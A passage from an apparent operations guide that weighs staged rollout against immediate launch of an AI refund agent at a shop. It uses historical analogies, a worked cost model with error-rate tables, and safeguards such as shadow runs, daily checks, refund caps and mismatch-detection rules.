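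Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at five in the morning on 3 September 1967. A gradual change would have been dangerous. With a 10% canary, one car in ten would have met the others head-on, and starting with one region would have created a hazard wherever a road crossed its border.

Sweden prepared for years to move from driving on the left to driving on the right, then switched all at once, at an hour when it could keep most traffic off the roads. Careful preparation followed by a single switch is the right model for any change that is more dangerous half done than either not started or finished.

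One such change at the shop would be recording refunds in cents instead of dollars. If some servers send "4000" for a $40 refund while the payment function still expects dollars, the customer receives $4,000. Knight Capital's losses also began during a partial rollout, with new code on seven servers and old code on the eighth.

Engineers can often make the halfway state safe. If every amount includes its unit, servers with the old and new formats can run side by side, and a staged rollout becomes possible again. If engineers can't make the halfway state safe, the shop should rehearse on a copy, pause refunds, change everything, check the result and turn refunds back on.

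Some tasks can't be done with partial authority. To exchange a lamp, the agent has to cancel the old order and place a new one. If it may cancel but not order, the customer ends up with neither lamp until an employee steps in. A shop should instead give the agent both powers on a small number of exchanges, so that it can complete each one. Freezing a stolen account also requires full authority, because if approval takes an hour, the thief can keep using the account in the meantime.

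Granting authority in stages helps little when a job happens only once, such as moving all customer records to a new database, because there is no later run in which to use the trust the agent has earned. A rehearsal, a tested backup and a person ready to stop the agent are more useful.

### Two months of staging against immediate launch

The shop can estimate what caution costs. The figures below are assumptions, and another operator should replace them with its own:

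- The agent could handle 1,000 refund requests a day, or 60,000 in 60 days.
- Each request it settles saves three minutes of staff time, worth $1.50.
- Staff decide 2% of requests wrongly, and every wrong decision costs $40, whether it is a payment or a refusal.
- With staging, the agent spends one month in shadow mode and one month settling 10% of requests, which makes 3,000 in all.
- Staging costs another $6,000, of which $1,500 pays for scoring 1,000 cases and the rest for engineers' time.
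- After 60 days, both plans lead to the same full release.

Let x be the agent's extra error rate, meaning its error rate minus the staff's 2%. Then the results over 60 days are:

```
immediate launch = 60,000 × (1.50 - 40x)
staged rollout   =  3,000 × (1.50 - 40x) - 6,000
```

The two are equal when x is 4.0%, so the choice flips at an agent error rate of about 6%.

| Agent's error rate | Immediate launch | Staged rollout | Better choice |
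|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $90,000 gain | $1,500 loss | Immediate, by $91,500 |
| 3.5% | $54,000 gain | $3,300 loss | Immediate, by $57,300 |
| 6% | $6,000 loss | $6,300 loss | About equal |
| 12% | $150,000 loss | $13,500 loss | Staged, by $136,500 |

At the 3.5% found in the earlier shadow run, two months of caution would cost the shop $57,300. The shop knows that figure only because it did a shadow run, and a vendor's score can't replace that run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that strong benchmark results for one kind of safeguard don't establish how often incidents happen in production.

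In practice, the shop would also check some of the agent's live decisions and turn it off if they were bad, which the table doesn't account for. Suppose staff check 100 decisions a day under either plan, at $150 a day, and need ten days to recognise and stop an agent with a 12% error rate. Immediate launch then loses $26,500, while the staged plan loses $6,000 because the shadow run exposes the problem before any money moves. A working switch and daily checks provide much of the protection that staging would, so if the agent's error rate must be either 3.5% or 12%, two months of staging is worthwhile only if the shop thinks the chance of 12% is above roughly 72%.

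A shorter trial does better. The shop could replay 1,000 saved requests from the past month, score them in a week and then launch. With the same daily check, this is worthwhile if the chance of a 12% agent is above about 35%. In the earlier example, such a run put the agent's extra error rate between roughly 0 and 3 percentage points, below the 4 points at which the decision would change. The shop would learn little more about ordinary mistakes from another seven weeks.

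#### When the errors are expensive

The result depends heavily on the loss per error. If each wrong decision costs $400 instead of $40, the choice changes at 0.4 extra percentage points of error, and a sample of 1,000 cases is too small to show whether the agent is above or below that threshold.

Rare but expensive errors matter in the same way. Suppose the 3.5% agent also occasionally emails one customer's details to another, costing $20,000 in legal work and lost business each time. If this happens more than about once in 20,000 requests, staging is cheaper over the 60 days, mainly because it postpones the loss. Unless the shop finds the fault during those two months, the agent will make the same mistake after the full release.

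During the shadow month, the agent decides 30,000 live requests, which gives a 78% chance that an email to the wrong customer appears among its drafts. That is too many drafts to read by hand, but the server can compare each address with the customer's own and flag every mismatch. For severe errors that a simple rule can recognise, the shop should run shadow mode on all its traffic and have the server check the results. The same rule should then block such emails in live operation, which protects customers even if the fault never appeared in the trial.

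A refund cap limits the loss from a runaway fault to $15,000 a day under either plan, provided that the immediate launch includes the cap. Without it, the faulty loop that paid $900,000 in an hour would wipe out almost three years of savings from a 3.5% agent.

For account closures, neither plan pays, since 60 days of them cost the shop only about $300 in staff time.
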